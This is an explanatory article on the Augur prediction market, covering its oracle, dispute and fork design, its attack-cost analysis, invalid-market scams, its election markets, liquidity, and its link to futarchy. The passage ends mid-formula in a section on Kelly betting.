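# Augur in the debates over futarchy, prediction markets and AI forecasting

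## What was Augur, and how was it meant to produce forecasts?

Augur was a prediction market platform on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people can publish programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Anyone could write a question about a future event, and anyone could bet on the answer. After the event, holders of a token named Reputation (REP), rather than a company, decided which answer was correct.

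Jack Peterson, Joey Krug and Jeremy Gardner founded Augur in 2014 and sold REP to the public in 2015, according to Omelchenko's *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* (2025). The sale raised about $5.5 million, according to Fortune (2018). Version 1 opened on July 9, 2018. The Block's *Augur sets launch date for v2 of its decentralized prediction market* (2020) reported that the developers had chosen July 28, 2020 for version 2. It also reported the main change for bettors, who could now bet in Dai, a token that tracks the US dollar, instead of ether, Ethereum's own volatile currency. The project's advisers included the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, a system in which voters would choose goals and betting markets would be used to choose policies.

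### How a price becomes a forecast

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. In the simplest case, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely values the contract at 70 cents on average, and so expects to profit by buying at 60 cents or selling at 80. If the price settles at 70 cents, one can read it as a 70% chance that the event will happen.

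Augur created its contracts, which it called shares, in matched sets. Suppose one trader offers 70 cents for a share of Yes and another offers 30 cents for a share of No. The program takes both sums, holds the dollar, and gives each trader a share. After the event, whoever holds the winning share collects the dollar, less fees, so the platform has no stake in the outcome.

Trading for profit should also pool what different people know, a process that economists call information aggregation. In an election market, a trader who has seen an unpublished poll can buy until the price matches the poll or they run out of money. Another trader who knows that the candidate is ill will sell. Neither has to explain their reasons or have credentials, and each moves the price in proportion to the money they risk. People who trade on bad information lose money to people with better information, and over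 time have less to trade with.

The project's whitepaper, *Augur* (2015), by Peterson, Krug and colleagues, relies on earlier research for the claim that such prices are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. But the economist Charles Manski, whose work it also cites, showed in 2004 that when traders hold different beliefs, a price may reveal only a range containing their average belief, with the price at the midpoint of that range. A reliable price also requires enough liquidity for an informed trader to place a sizeable bet without moving the price far, and traders who trust that the right side will get paid. If they doubt that, the price becomes a forecast of the payout decision as well as of the event.

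### Why remove the operator?

Before Augur, the best-known public prediction market was Intrade, a company in Dublin. In November 2012 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued it for offering contracts to Americans outside a regulated exchange, and Intrade told its American customers to close their accounts. In March 2013 it stopped all trading, citing possible irregularities in its books. The regulator had cut off a large part of the market by suing one firm, which also held the remaining traders' deposits.

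Augur's founders wanted a market without a firm as intermediary. A program on Ethereum would hold the money people bet. Augur's developers could not spend that money, cancel an order or choose an outcome, according to the 2019 revision of the whitepaper, *Augur*, by Peterson, Krug and colleagues. In a tweet quoted by CoinDesk (2019), Krug later described the appeal as "no limit, low fees, global liquidity", and added that not having to trust anyone was an important part of making this possible.

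Each item on that list affects the quality of the forecast. PredictIt, an American exchange that opened in 2014 under a regulator's waiver, let each trader put at most $850 into a contract, which limited how far a trader who was sure a price was wrong could correct it. Fees have a similar effect, since nobody will correct a two-cent error if the trade costs three cents. Global access brings in people with local knowledge. Letting users write the questions mattered too, because an operator lists what it thinks will be popular or what its lawyers will allow. "Anyone can create a market," Tom Kysar of the Forecast Foundation, which developed Augur, told Fortune. The magazine's own example was a soybean farmer who bets that trade talks between the United States and China will fail, and so recovers part of the loss if they do.

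Intrade's staff determined the outcome of each event, a step called resolving the market. A blockchain program cannot do this alone, so it needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies the outcome. Most of Augur's originality was in how it resolved markets.

### How the oracle worked

The person who wrote a question set its end date, named a source for the answer (such as a government department or common knowledge), and chose someone to report the result. The writer also put down two deposits. The writer lost the first if the question turned out to be defective, and the second, which was in REP, if the chosen reporter failed to report or gave an answer that others later overturned.

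After the event, the chosen reporter had a short period to report (24 hours under version 2.0 of *Augur*). If they didn't, anyone could file a report, and the market creator's forfeited deposit became the stake behind that answer. Whoever filed it therefore risked none of their own money but gained only if they were right.

The first report became the tentative outcome, and a dispute round began. Any holder of REP who thought the answer was wrong could stake tokens on a different one, alone or with others. If the stake reached a required size, called the bond, the new answer became the tentative outcome and another round opened. If it fell short, the stakers got their tokens back. An answer that went unchallenged for a full round became final, and the program paid the bettors.

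The size of the bond followed a formula:

B = 2A − 3S

Here A is all the REP staked on the market so far, on every answer, and S is the part already on the answer that the challengers support. Suppose the first reporter stakes 1 REP on Yes. To overturn that in favour of No, challengers need 2 × 1 − 3 × 0 = 2 REP. The total is now 3, of which 1 is on Yes, so restoring Yes takes 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3 REP. If both sides persist, the stakes grow like this:

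| Step | REP added | Total on Yes | Total on No | Tentative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Dispute 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Dispute 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Dispute 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | No |
| Dispute 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 | Yes |

The formula is designed so that after every successful dispute, the leading answer has exactly twice as much REP staked on it as all the others combined. If the market ends after the second dispute with Yes as the answer, those who staked the 4 REP on Yes receive the 2 REP staked on No, a return of 50%. The return is the same however long the dispute lasts, so a person who spots a false answer knows in advance the return for correcting it. Version 2 destroyed a fifth of the losing stake before sharing out the rest, which reduced the return to 40%.

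From the second dispute on, the bond doubled each time the two sides traded places. A bond of 2.5% of the 11 million REP, or 275,000 REP, triggered the last resort, a fork. Version 2.0 of *Augur* calculates that a market starting from the smallest permitted first stake, 0.35 REP, must settle or fork within 20 rounds. Once a bond passed 0.02% of all REP, the rounds slowed to one a week to give honest holders time to raise money for the next bond.

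A fork split the platform into separate copies, called universes, one for each possible answer. The possible answers were Yes, No and Invalid, which was meant for defective questions. Holders had up to 60 days to move their REP into one of these universes, and could not move it back. The universe that received the most REP won, and its answer became final. During the fork, no other disputed market could settle.

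The designers expected forks to be very rare and the threat of one to be the main deterrent to false reporting. They reasoned that nobody would bet in a universe whose reporters had lied. Without bets, REP in that universe would earn no fees and would be worth nothing. A holder who moved tokens to a false answer would therefore destroy their value, even if the false answer won. Because everyone in a small dispute could foresee this, they would have reason to report truthfully from the start. The argument went untested for years. In 2020 Augur's developers said, in a statement that Crowdfund Insider quoted, that no market in version 1 had ever come near the threshold for a fork.

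It also assumes that people agree on what the truth is, and the designers admitted that they might not. In 2006 the exchange TradeSports took bets on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on July 5, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it, so TradeSports paid those who had bet against the launch. If Augur's holders had faced the same question, some could have reported what happened and others what the contract's wording implied, all in good faith. Version 2.0 of *Augur* acknowledges that such a fork might leave REP with some value in more than one universe. Holders who backed the losing side would then lose less than the argument for honesty requires.

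### What a false answer would cost

The designers also asked when a rich attacker could profit from forcing a fork and winning it with a lie. At most, the attacker could gain all the money in unsettled bets, which traders call open interest. To win, the attacker must move more REP into a false universe than honest holders move into the true one, and all of that REP then becomes worthless. The oracle is safe against an attacker who cares only about money if

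m × V > I + J

where V is the market value of all REP, m is the share of REP that honest holders move to the true universe, I is the open interest on Augur, and J is the open interest in outside markets that copy Augur's results. (If m is above one half, no attack can succeed at any price.)

The version 1 whitepaper, *Augur*, concludes that the total supply of REP had to be worth more than 7.5 times Augur's open interest. It assumes that only a fifth of REP would arrive in the true universe in time, and that outside markets would hold up to half as much money as Augur's own. With $1 million of bets on Augur and $500,000 outside, an attacker could gain $1.5 million but would have to sacrifice a fifth of all REP. That fifth must therefore be worth more than $1.5 million, and the whole supply more than $7.5 million. Fortune put the value of all REP at about $377 million on launch day, which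 by this rule could have protected some $50 million in bets.

Version 2 permanently locked any REP whose owner failed to move it within the 60 days, so the designers assumed that nearly everyone would move their REP and that at least half of all REP would go to the true universe. Setting m to one half lowers the multiple to 3, but they aimed for 5 to leave a margin. This design is more efficient because it assumes that token holders pay attention.

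Outside markets weaken the condition in two ways. A website could take bets on the same question and pay out according to Augur's answer, so its open interest would add to the potential gain from corrupting that answer. If outside bets came to four times Augur's own, the version 1 multiple would rise from 7.5 to 25. The site would also have no reporters to pay, so it could charge lower fees than Augur and draw traders away, reducing REP holders' income and therefore the value of REP. The designers called these markets parasitic and had no remedy for them. They could not measure the problem, since a copying market can operate entirely off the blockchain, and they accepted that nobody could be certain the oracle was secure.

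The reporting fee was meant to keep REP valuable enough relative to the bets outstanding. Version 2.0 of *Augur* set the fee initially at 1% of each payout and adjusted it weekly, between 0.01% and 33.3%, raising it whenever REP was worth too little. The promise of low fees therefore held only while investors valued REP highly. If REP's price fell too far relative to the bets outstanding, the program would raise fees, and the traders whose activity gave REP its value would have a reason to leave.

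### Questions with no proper answer

Augur had no editor to check questions, so some were bound to be ambiguous or unanswerable. Reporters were supposed to mark these Invalid. In version 1, an Invalid market paid the same amount for a share in any outcome, so holders in a Yes/No market received 50 cents per share, whatever the share had cost them.

This rule distorted prices, though it looks fair. If an event has a 5% chance and there is a 20% chance that reporters will reject the question, a share of Yes is worth 0.8 × 5 cents plus 0.2 × 50 cents, or 14 cents. Someone who read that price as a probability would think the event almost three times as likely as traders did. The rule also rewarded fraud. BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019) describes people who planted subtle mistakes in a question, bet on an answer that could not win, and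 collected an equal share when reporters threw the question out.

Version 2 made Invalid an outcome that people could trade. The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019) quotes Augur's developers as explaining that if bids for Invalid stayed above 20 cents, this suggested a greater than 20% chance that the market was Invalid, and cautious users should stay away. This reading makes sense only if each Invalid share receives the whole dollar and the other shares get nothing. Yet version 2.0 of *Augur* still says that all shares are paid equally, as under the old rule. That sentence is probably left over from an earlier version, since the same document puts the question-writer's deposit in Dai in its main text and in ether in an appendix, but it does conflict with the developers' explanation. If Invalid shares did receive the whole dollar, the fraud was no longer profitable, but an honest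 bettor who had the facts right could lose the full stake because the question was badly worded.

### Dormancy, revival and a fork

Augur never kept many users, and it became dormant after version 2. On March 31, 2025, the newly formed Lituus Foundation announced a "reboot", which its *Our Work On Augur* describes as rebuilding "after years of project dormancy". The foundation bought up REP and began work on a prototype, but paused that work after finding a serious flaw in the incentives.

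By then the foundation's aim had shifted from running a betting platform to selling the oracle as a service to other platforms. A January 2026 whitepaper set out the design, which would issue and auction new REP after a fork, so that an attacker would have to buy control twice. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, an attack would cost about 134% of the market value of all REP, compared with 92% under the old design. An attack would therefore still cost little if REP's market value were low.

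Meanwhile Micah Zoltu, one of the whitepaper's co-authors, had set out to cause a fork. By October 2025 Zoltu had collected 200,000 REP from supporters, who knew they would lose it. Zoltu told Omelchenko that nobody had ever seen the mechanism work in the real world, because triggering it is unprofitable by design. Zoltu also wanted to remove REP holders who no longer paid attention.

The fork went ahead in 2026. Lituus Foundation's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week contest in which REP holders staked against an attacker. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article, reports that the disputed market concerned NASA's Artemis II moon mission and that holders had two months to choose a universe. The best evidence of the outcome is CoinGecko's price listing, *AUGUR*, which shows about 6.5 million tokens under the ticker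 REPV2_YES_1. This suggests that the Yes universe won with roughly 60% of the original 11 million REP. Some of the remainder may be older REP that never moved to version 2.

If that reading is right, more than half of all REP ended up on one side, as the version 2 design had assumed. The syndicated article overstates the case by presenting the fork as a trial under "real incentives". Zoltu had picked a time when Augur had no active markets, so there were no bets to steal, and the attackers had agreed to lose. The exercise tested the software and whether holders were paying attention, but not whether the oracle can withstand someone who would profit from corrupting it. CoinGecko values all the REP in the Yes universe at about $5 million and reports $242 of trading in a day. Under version 2's threefold rule, that value would protect less than $1.7 million in bets.

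## How useful were the forecasts Augur's markets produced?

Augur had few users, even in its first month. CoinDesk's *Where Have All the Augur Users Gone?* reported that daily users fell from about 300 on launch day in July 2018 to 66 by early August. Only 33 open markets had at least 10 ether of liquidity, then worth a few thousand dollars. Roberts (2018), in *Decentralized Apps Like CryptoKitties Are Stalling*, reported fewer than 50 users later that month.

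Most of the money went into a few questions. Users opened nearly 320 markets in the first week, but most attracted no bets, according to CoinDesk's *Augur Betting Volumes Just Topped $1 Million (And They're Accelerating)*. About half of the open interest was in a single market, on whether ether would be worth more than $500 at the end of the year. Ether already traded around the clock on large exchanges, so Augur's few bettors had little information to add. Some smaller markets covered questions that no ordinary exchange would list. A user named Liquidity Health opened markets on the spread of diseases such as Nipah virus, hoping that better predictions would help fight them. MedCredits, a company planning to sell tokens to the public, opened one on whether it would release its application on time. The odds rose from 20% to 85% with about $5,000 at stake, a sum so small that the company could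 have moved the odds itself.

Joey Krug guessed that bugs had put off early users. Krug later added that the World Cup had ended and the software was still clumsy, and expected it to take two or three years before the average person could use it. Ryan Berckmans, who co-founded a website that listed Augur's markets, blamed the lack of liquidity and compared Augur to a grocery store with empty shelves, where shoppers stay away because there is nothing to buy and the store doesn't restock because nobody comes.

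Later events suggest that better software would not have been enough. CoinDesk's *Prediction Markets' Time Has Come, but They Aren't Ready for It* (2020) reports that a startup named Veil built a simpler site on top of Augur and adapted it for the 2020 election, but soon shut down, citing lack of demand. Evidence from a much larger market also suggests that participation improves prices. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) cites research on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, where pricing inconsistencies shrank as more people joined.

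### The 2018 House market

Version 1's largest market was "Which party will control the House after 2018 U.S. Midterm Election?" About 360 people had bet $1.6 million in ether on it by the morning after the vote, according to The Block's *Results* (2018). The matching Senate market drew $24,000 from five people. The Block also reported that PredictIt's House market had more than 900,000 participants. That figure is probably a count of shares, because The Block's *Auguring the 2018 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2018) notes that PredictIt allowed at most 5,000 traders per contract.

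Shortly before the vote, Augur's price implied a 66% chance of a Democratic House, against 88% from the poll-based model of the website FiveThirtyEight, as CoinDesk's *US Elections Push Augur's Total Ether Bets Over $2 Million* (2018) reported. The Block then recorded the odds every hour on election day. These are some of its figures for a Democratic House:

| Time (EST) | Augur | PredictIt | FiveThirtyEight |
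|---|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | 74% | 73% | 88% |
| 5 p.m. | 69% | 71% | 88% |
| 8 p.m. | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| 9 p.m. | 70% | 59% | 55% |
| 10 p.m. | 85% | 90% | 69% |
| 11 p.m. | 95% | 97% | 94% |

The Block concluded that Augur and PredictIt were both following FiveThirtyEight. The figures only partly support this. All three fell at 9 p.m., and hourly readings are too infrequent to show which moved first. By 10 p.m. both markets had recovered much further than FiveThirtyEight, which caught up an hour later. Augur fell less than PredictIt at 9 p.m., perhaps because its traders judged the early results better or because few of them were trading. The second explanation fits Augur's Senate market, where the Republicans' price stayed at 88% from 8 p.m. to 11 p.m. while FiveThirtyEight's forecast went from 88% to 100%.

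The Democrats won the House, but the market's end date fell in December, before the new members took their seats in January. The question's writer therefore reported "Republicans" as the answer. Gerard (2018), in *Augur election bet, Po.et cuts staff, BCTerminal sues The Block*, quotes the reporter as "truly sorry for any damage to traders" caused by the ambiguity. REP holders disputed the answer. By early January the tentative outcome had switched from Republicans to Democrats and back twice, according to the newsletter writer Tony Sheng. The market finally settled as Democrats, according to Binance's *Augur design flaws*.

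Most bettors got the result they had expected, but the winners waited more than a month. Binance describes the market as a deliberate trap, in which people sold Democratic shares after the vote to buyers who thought they could not lose. The reporter's apology suggests an honest mistake. Either way, the price after the vote reflected how traders expected REP holders to interpret one sentence.

Better wording would have prevented this. Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities instead of placing bets, asked nearly the same question, *Will Democrats win control of the US House of Representatives in 2018*. The question defined control as 218 seats and could resolve once reliable media had called enough races. If doubt remained, resolution could wait until the new House elected a Speaker in January.

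### Profiting from flawed questions

Some question writers deliberately created misleading markets to profit from version 1's equal payout in Invalid markets. Krug told BreakerMag that about 95% of these misleading markets used an end date that did not match the question.

One such market asked for the price of ether at the end of March 2019 and offered three ranges: below $100, $100 to $1,000, and above $1,000. Its description referred to the end of the day on March 31, but the market expired several hours earlier. Binance explains how the writer of such a question could make money. The writer first trades between their own accounts to make the market look busy and move it up the listings. They then offer shares in the obvious answer, here the middle range, at a low price. If a buyer pays 67 cents for a share that seems certain to pay a dollar, the seller puts up the other 33 cents and keeps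 the shares in the two unlikely ranges. If reporters choose Invalid because of the mismatch, each of the three shares pays 33 cents, so the buyer loses half their money and the seller doubles theirs. If reporters overlook the mismatch and accept the middle range, the seller loses the 33 cents.

The question writer's deposit was supposed to prevent this, but it was no larger for a big market than for a small one. It was also meant to rise whenever more than 1% of markets turned out Invalid. Brave New Coin's *Augur scam highlights ‘code is law’ vulnerability of prediction markets* quotes Krug as saying that the rate had reached 10%, while a bug kept the deposit from rising.

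Krug still thought the problem was limited. A single person had created the misleading markets, and Krug told The Next Web (2019) that this was only the second popular market with that exact flaw. That is compatible with the 10% rate, since most markets had few or no bets. But traders who could not tell good questions from bad ones had to allow for the risk in every price. Some users began opening markets on whether other markets were valid. The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020) reported that version 2 addressed the loophole, more than a year after these complaints.

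### The 2020 presidential election

Augur attracted money again before the 2020 election. Its open interest passed $1 million in October, helped by Catnip, a simpler site for trading Augur's shares, according to The Block's *Open interest on Augur prediction markets passes $1M*. On election day, a share paying $1 if Donald Trump lost cost about 60 cents on Catnip, according to Beck's *Who Will Win the US Election*. PredictIt put Joe Biden's chance of winning at 61%, and FiveThirtyEight put it at about 90%.

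Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, bet on this market and described the experience in *Prediction Markets: Tales from the Election* (2021). Critics had blamed PredictIt's high price for Trump on its fees and its limits on bets. Buterin pointed out that Augur's prices were similar even though it had no such limits, so limits cannot be the whole explanation. However, Augur's price may not have been independent evidence, because few people who knew much about politics could easily trade there, and those who did trade could look up PredictIt's price.

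The market's prices were harder to explain after the vote. The share that paid $1 if Trump lost stayed at around 85 cents for more than a month, while one legal challenge after another failed. After the Supreme Court rejected Trump's case on December 11, the price rose only to 88 cents. Buterin, who had started with $2,000, eventually bet $308,249 and made a profit of $56,803. The essay considers four reasons why so few others made the same bet.

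Traders may have worried that Augur's program would fail or that Trump's supporters would corrupt the reporting. Buterin came to doubt this because Invalid shares cost less than 2 cents, even though an attacker could have made 50 times their money by buying them and forcing that outcome. The low price shows that few people expected a false Invalid, but traders could still have feared that REP holders would declare Trump the winner or that hackers would steal the deposits. Buterin allowed a 3% chance for these other failures, which would explain about 3 of the missing 15 cents if everyone had agreed with him.

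**Locked-up capital.** The profit was 18% in about two months, or 175% a year if compounded. Buterin did not want to sell ether to place the bet, so he borrowed Dai against ether worth more than three times as much, which tied up about $1 million. With the 3% risk included, he put the annual return at about 35%, which might not impress people used to the gains elsewhere in cryptocurrency. Trump's supporters needed only about $60,000 to take the other side of his whole bet. Locked-up capital is a strong explanation for traders who wanted to keep their ether, but a weaker one for anyone holding dollars, who could have earned the full 18%.

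Augur was technically difficult to use. A fault in its own site kept Buterin from placing orders there. He could buy only about $1,000 of shares directly on Catnip before the price became too unfavourable. He could raise that limit to between $5,000 and $10,000 by converting Dai into a full set of shares and selling the ones that paid if Trump won. Transaction fees were another obstacle. In September a co-founder of Gnosis, which led the development of the rival market Omen, told CoinDesk that bets under $1,000 made no economic sense. Fees seem to have been less of a problem by election day, when Beck found that each of the three approvals needed to start using Augur cost about 50 cents.

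Too few people were willing and able to make the trades that would have corrected the price. A trader needed confidence in their view of American politics, spare money in cryptocurrency, the skill to use the software, and the nerve to leave the money there for two months. Buterin also suspected that many clever people assume an obvious opportunity must have a catch. The main evidence is his own behaviour, since even he, Ethereum's co-founder, held back until November. The shortage of willing traders cannot be separated from the other causes using prices alone, and they probably worked together.

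### What a working market needs

The writer and former trader Zvi Mowshowitz lists five conditions for a successful prediction market. The terms must be well defined. Winners must be paid quickly. The bet must be likely to reach a result, so that people do not tie up money for nothing. Insiders must not know so much that everyone else stays away. Enough people must care about the question and disagree about the answer, including some who will lose money to better-informed traders.

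Augur left the first condition to whoever wrote the question, and the House market shows what could go wrong with even the most popular question. Augur was slow to settle by design, because every answer had to stay open to challenge for a period. Catnip's election market was not due to settle until after January 22, more than eleven weeks after the vote. In a liquid market, traders can avoid such a wait by selling early, but on Augur a large holder would have pushed the price down by selling. Invalid outcomes broke the third condition more severely than a cancelled bet would, because version 1 did not refund what each person had paid.

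Whether a market met the last two conditions depended on its topic. Elections meet both, because insiders rarely know the result and millions of people have opinions. The MedCredits market fit them much less well, because the company knew more than anyone about its own progress and could choose whether to finish on time. The disease markets may have been the most useful on the platform, but few bettors had a view on Nipah virus. Even Omen's market on the presidential election attracted less money than its market on an Ethereum upgrade, according to CoinDesk.

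### Paying for liquidity

Mowshowitz argues that a sponsor who wants a forecast can make up for many of these weaknesses by paying for it. One way is to fund an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and expects to lose money to people who know more than it does. Robin Hanson designed the best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule. It keeps track of how many shares it has sold in each of n possible outcomes, q₁ to qₙ, and calculates

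C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A trader pays the amount by which their purchase increases C. The price of a share in outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets, so the prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses b, and the larger b is, the less a given purchase moves the price.

The sponsor can lose at most b ln n, where n is the number of outcomes. C equals b ln n before anyone trades, so at any point the program has collected C minus b ln n. It must eventually pay $1 for each share in the winning outcome, and C is never smaller than the number of those shares. With b = 100 and two outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about $69.

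If this market opens at 50% and a trader knows the true chance is 70%, the trader can move the price to 70% by buying about 85 shares of Yes for $51. The trader gains $34 if the event happens and loses $51 if it does not, for an average profit of about $8. The sponsor pays this profit in return for a better forecast. With b = 10, the average profit would be 82 cents, which Ethereum's fees could easily exceed.

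Augur's original 2015 design included a market maker. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) traces it to an earlier proposal, Truthcoin, in which the question writer set the opening prices and risked a limited sum. By the launch in 2018, the developers had replaced it with an order book, where a trader has to find someone willing to take the other side. *Decentralized Prediction Markets*, a student report by Zhan, Lau and colleagues, attributes the change to transaction fees, since Ethereum charges for each step of a calculation and the market maker's logarithms take many steps. The report gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible. Gnosis offered a version of Hanson's logarithmic rule on Ethereum, so the design was possible, though expensive.

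Because Augur used an order book, question writers did not have to pay for a subsidy, but an obscure question had no price until two people with opposing views happened to find it. Catnip later brought back automated trading, with a simpler formula and money that other users had deposited, but only for the presidential election, which already had the most interest.

### How accurate were the prices?

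Nobody appears to have published a calibration study of Augur. Rahman and colleagues, who reviewed more than a hundred projects, list comparing the accuracy of different platforms as a gap in the research. A calibration study would need about 320 independent questions priced at 70 cents to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often events at that price happen. Augur's users opened about as many markets at any price in the first week, and most of those had no bets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a calibration study of two later exchanges, uses more than 200,000 contracts from each.

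A few elections show very little about which forecaster is better. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight gave the eventual winner a 90% chance and Augur gave him about 60%. That result should multiply the odds that FiveThirtyEight is the better forecaster by 90/60, or 1.5. On the morning of the 2018 election, FiveThirtyEight gave the party that won the House an 88% chance and Augur gave it 74%, which multiplies the odds by another 1.2. But Augur did better on the Senate, where its five bettors had the Republicans at 90% and FiveThirtyEight had them at 81%. Together, the three results would make someone who started undecided only about 62% confident that FiveThirtyEight is better. Buterin also thought the 2020 comparison was ambiguous, because the markets' odds seemed to imply a close result, which was nearer to Biden's actual margin than FiveThirtyEight's central forecast was.

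The prices after the 2020 vote are stronger evidence of a fault, because traders had far less left to predict. A 15% chance for Trump was defensible in early November, when nobody knew how the courts would respond. It was much harder to defend a month later, after the challenges had failed, and a 12% chance after the Supreme Court's decision was harder still.

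## Could markets like Augur's have run a futarchy?

Some of Augur's supporters hoped that betting markets would one day be used to choose policies as well as to make forecasts, as Robin Hanson had proposed in 2000. In his short manifesto, *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might combine GDP with health, leisure, happiness and the environment. Speculators then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. When market prices clearly indicate that a proposal would raise expected welfare, it becomes law.

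Hanson argues that democracies often adopt harmful policies because they ignore people who know better. Markets give those people a reason to speak up, and bets on a nation's welfare can pay out because people can tell fairly easily afterwards whether it has done well. The manifesto's evidence includes orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. These are forecasts of a single quantity, but choosing a policy takes two forecasts, one of what will happen if the policy goes ahead and one if it does not.

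### One market for each option

Vitalik Buterin took up the idea soon after proposing Ethereum, in *An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014). He gives the example of a government that is deciding whether to bail out its banks and judges success by GDP ten years later. One market trades a token that pays $1 per trillion dollars of GDP if the bailout happens, and a second trades a token that pays the same if it does not. Over two weeks the first token averages $24.94 and the second $26.20, so traders expect GDP to be $1.26 trillion higher without the bailout. The government decides against the bailout, and everyone who traded in the bailout market gets their money back. Ten years later, the other market pays out according to actual GDP.

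Hanson calls the refunded trades "called-off bets". A buyer in the bailout market does not need to consider how likely a bailout is, only what GDP would be if it happened, because the trade is refunded otherwise.

The refund also makes small effects hard to trade on. Buterin imagines an analyst who expects a company's shares to reach $7.20 if its chief executive stays, give or take $2.50, and who thinks the executive adds only 8 cents to that price. One market prices the shares at $7.70 if the executive stays, and another prices them at $7.40 if not, a difference of 30 cents. To bet that this gap is too wide, the analyst would sell in the first market and buy in the second. But the executive will probably stay, and then the second bet is refunded and the analyst is left with a large, risky bet against the company as a whole. Buterin concludes that futarchy would suit big decisions better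 than fine-grained ones.

### From Hanson to Augur and Gnosis

Buterin contacted Hanson with questions in 2014, according to CoinDesk's *The Father of Futarchy Has an Idea to Reshape DAO Governance* (2016). Late that year Matt Liston, whom CoinDesk describes as a co-founder of Augur, sought Hanson as an adviser. Hanson formally became one in August 2015, after Liston had left. Buterin was also an early supporter of Augur, and wrote in *From prediction markets to info finance* that he had used it since 2015.

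Yet the first plans to test futarchy on Ethereum involved a rival platform, Gnosis. In April 2016 the Ethereum Foundation gave Liston and Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of Gnosis, $15,000 for three experiments over three months. Two would reward people for manipulating a market. The third would test a market on whether to hire a chief executive, where the candidate and their associates had an interest in the result. Liston and Köppelmann do not appear to have published any findings.

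Gnosis also proposed using futarchy in The DAO, an Ethereum fund that had raised more than $150 million and whose members voted on which projects to finance. A hacker took about a third of its money in June 2016, and The DAO closed before it could adopt the idea.

Hanson had proposed a larger test in a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation. It would use markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether each chief executive left in the next quarter. Hanson guessed that these markets would cost about $1 million to set up. The decisions would be unambiguous, and their consequences would show fairly quickly.

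People put the markets that did open to other uses. In 2020 Hanson complained that people were using them to forecast who would win elections rather than what would follow. After that year's election, Buterin agreed that slightly more accurate odds on the next president have little social value, while good estimates of each option's consequences have a great deal.

### Why Augur could not call off a bet

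Version 1 of Augur had no refunds. The closest equivalent was the Invalid outcome, which paid every share in a market equally. Suppose people bet on whether traffic will fall if a city builds a bridge, and the city decides not to build it. Reporters would mark the market Invalid. Someone who had paid 70 cents for a share of Yes would get back 50, and the person who had paid 30 cents for No would also get 50. *Augur*, the version 1 whitepaper, explains that the program could not reverse trades, because users could pass shares directly to one another and the money they paid was no longer under Augur's control.

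Paying 50 cents a share in the market for the rejected option would have made the prices misleading. Suppose success has a 40% chance under option A and a 30% chance under option B, and traders are 90% sure the city will choose A. A share of success is then worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41 cents in A's market and 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 48 cents in B's. A city that followed the prices would choose B, the worse option. Each decision would also leave one market Invalid, and its creator would lose a deposit. Version 2 let traders buy Invalid shares, but it didn't guarantee refunds either, since someone who paid 70 cents for a Yes share could lose all of it.

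There was a way around this. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, split a dollar into four claims, one for each combination of a decision (whether to move American troops) and an outcome (whether there is a war). An Augur user could have written a single question with four such answers. In this example, a trader buys one share of "A and success" and 0.6 of each B share:

| Outcome | Price per share | Shares bought | Cost | Payout to the trader |
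|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and success | $0.30 | 1 | $0.30 | $1.00 |
| A and failure | $0.20 | 0 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| B and success | $0.20 | 0.6 | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| B and failure | $0.30 | 0.6 | $0.18 | $0.60 |

The trader pays 60 cents in total and gets it all back if the decision is B. If the decision is A, the trader has paid 60 cents for a chance at a dollar, which is a fair price if A has a 60% chance of success. Anyone can calculate the same figure from the share prices by dividing the 30 cents for "A and success" by the 50 cents for both A shares. The equivalent figure for B is 40%, so the market favours A.

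*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) argues that a single market of this kind is better than called-off bets in any case. It would have been awkward on Augur, because the trader had to buy three kinds of share, each from its own order book, and most of the platform's order books were nearly empty. Hanson warns in his slides that the number of possible conditional bets grows roughly with the square of the number of events, which spreads traders even more thinly. His remedy was an automated market maker, which Augur's developers had dropped.

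A footnote in the whitepaper also mentions a feature that would have produced true refunds. Later versions were to support markets priced in the shares of other markets. A trader could then turn a dollar into two shares, one that pays $1 if the city chooses A and one that pays $1 if it chooses B, and use only the first to bet on A's success. If the city chose B, the bet would be worthless, but the second share would return the dollar. Version 2 introduced betting with Dai instead.

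### Can a rich trader buy the decision?

Refunds do not stop someone who is willing to lose money to get a particular decision. In the 2021 essay on his election bet, which HackerNoon republished, Buterin worked through how much a trader should bet on A if the trader believes A has a 50% chance of success and B has 45%, but the market has A at 40% and B at 55%.

Buterin uses the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, under which people maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader who believes A's chance is p, and stakes a fraction r of their wealth at price c, maximises

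p × ln(1 − r + r/c) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − r)

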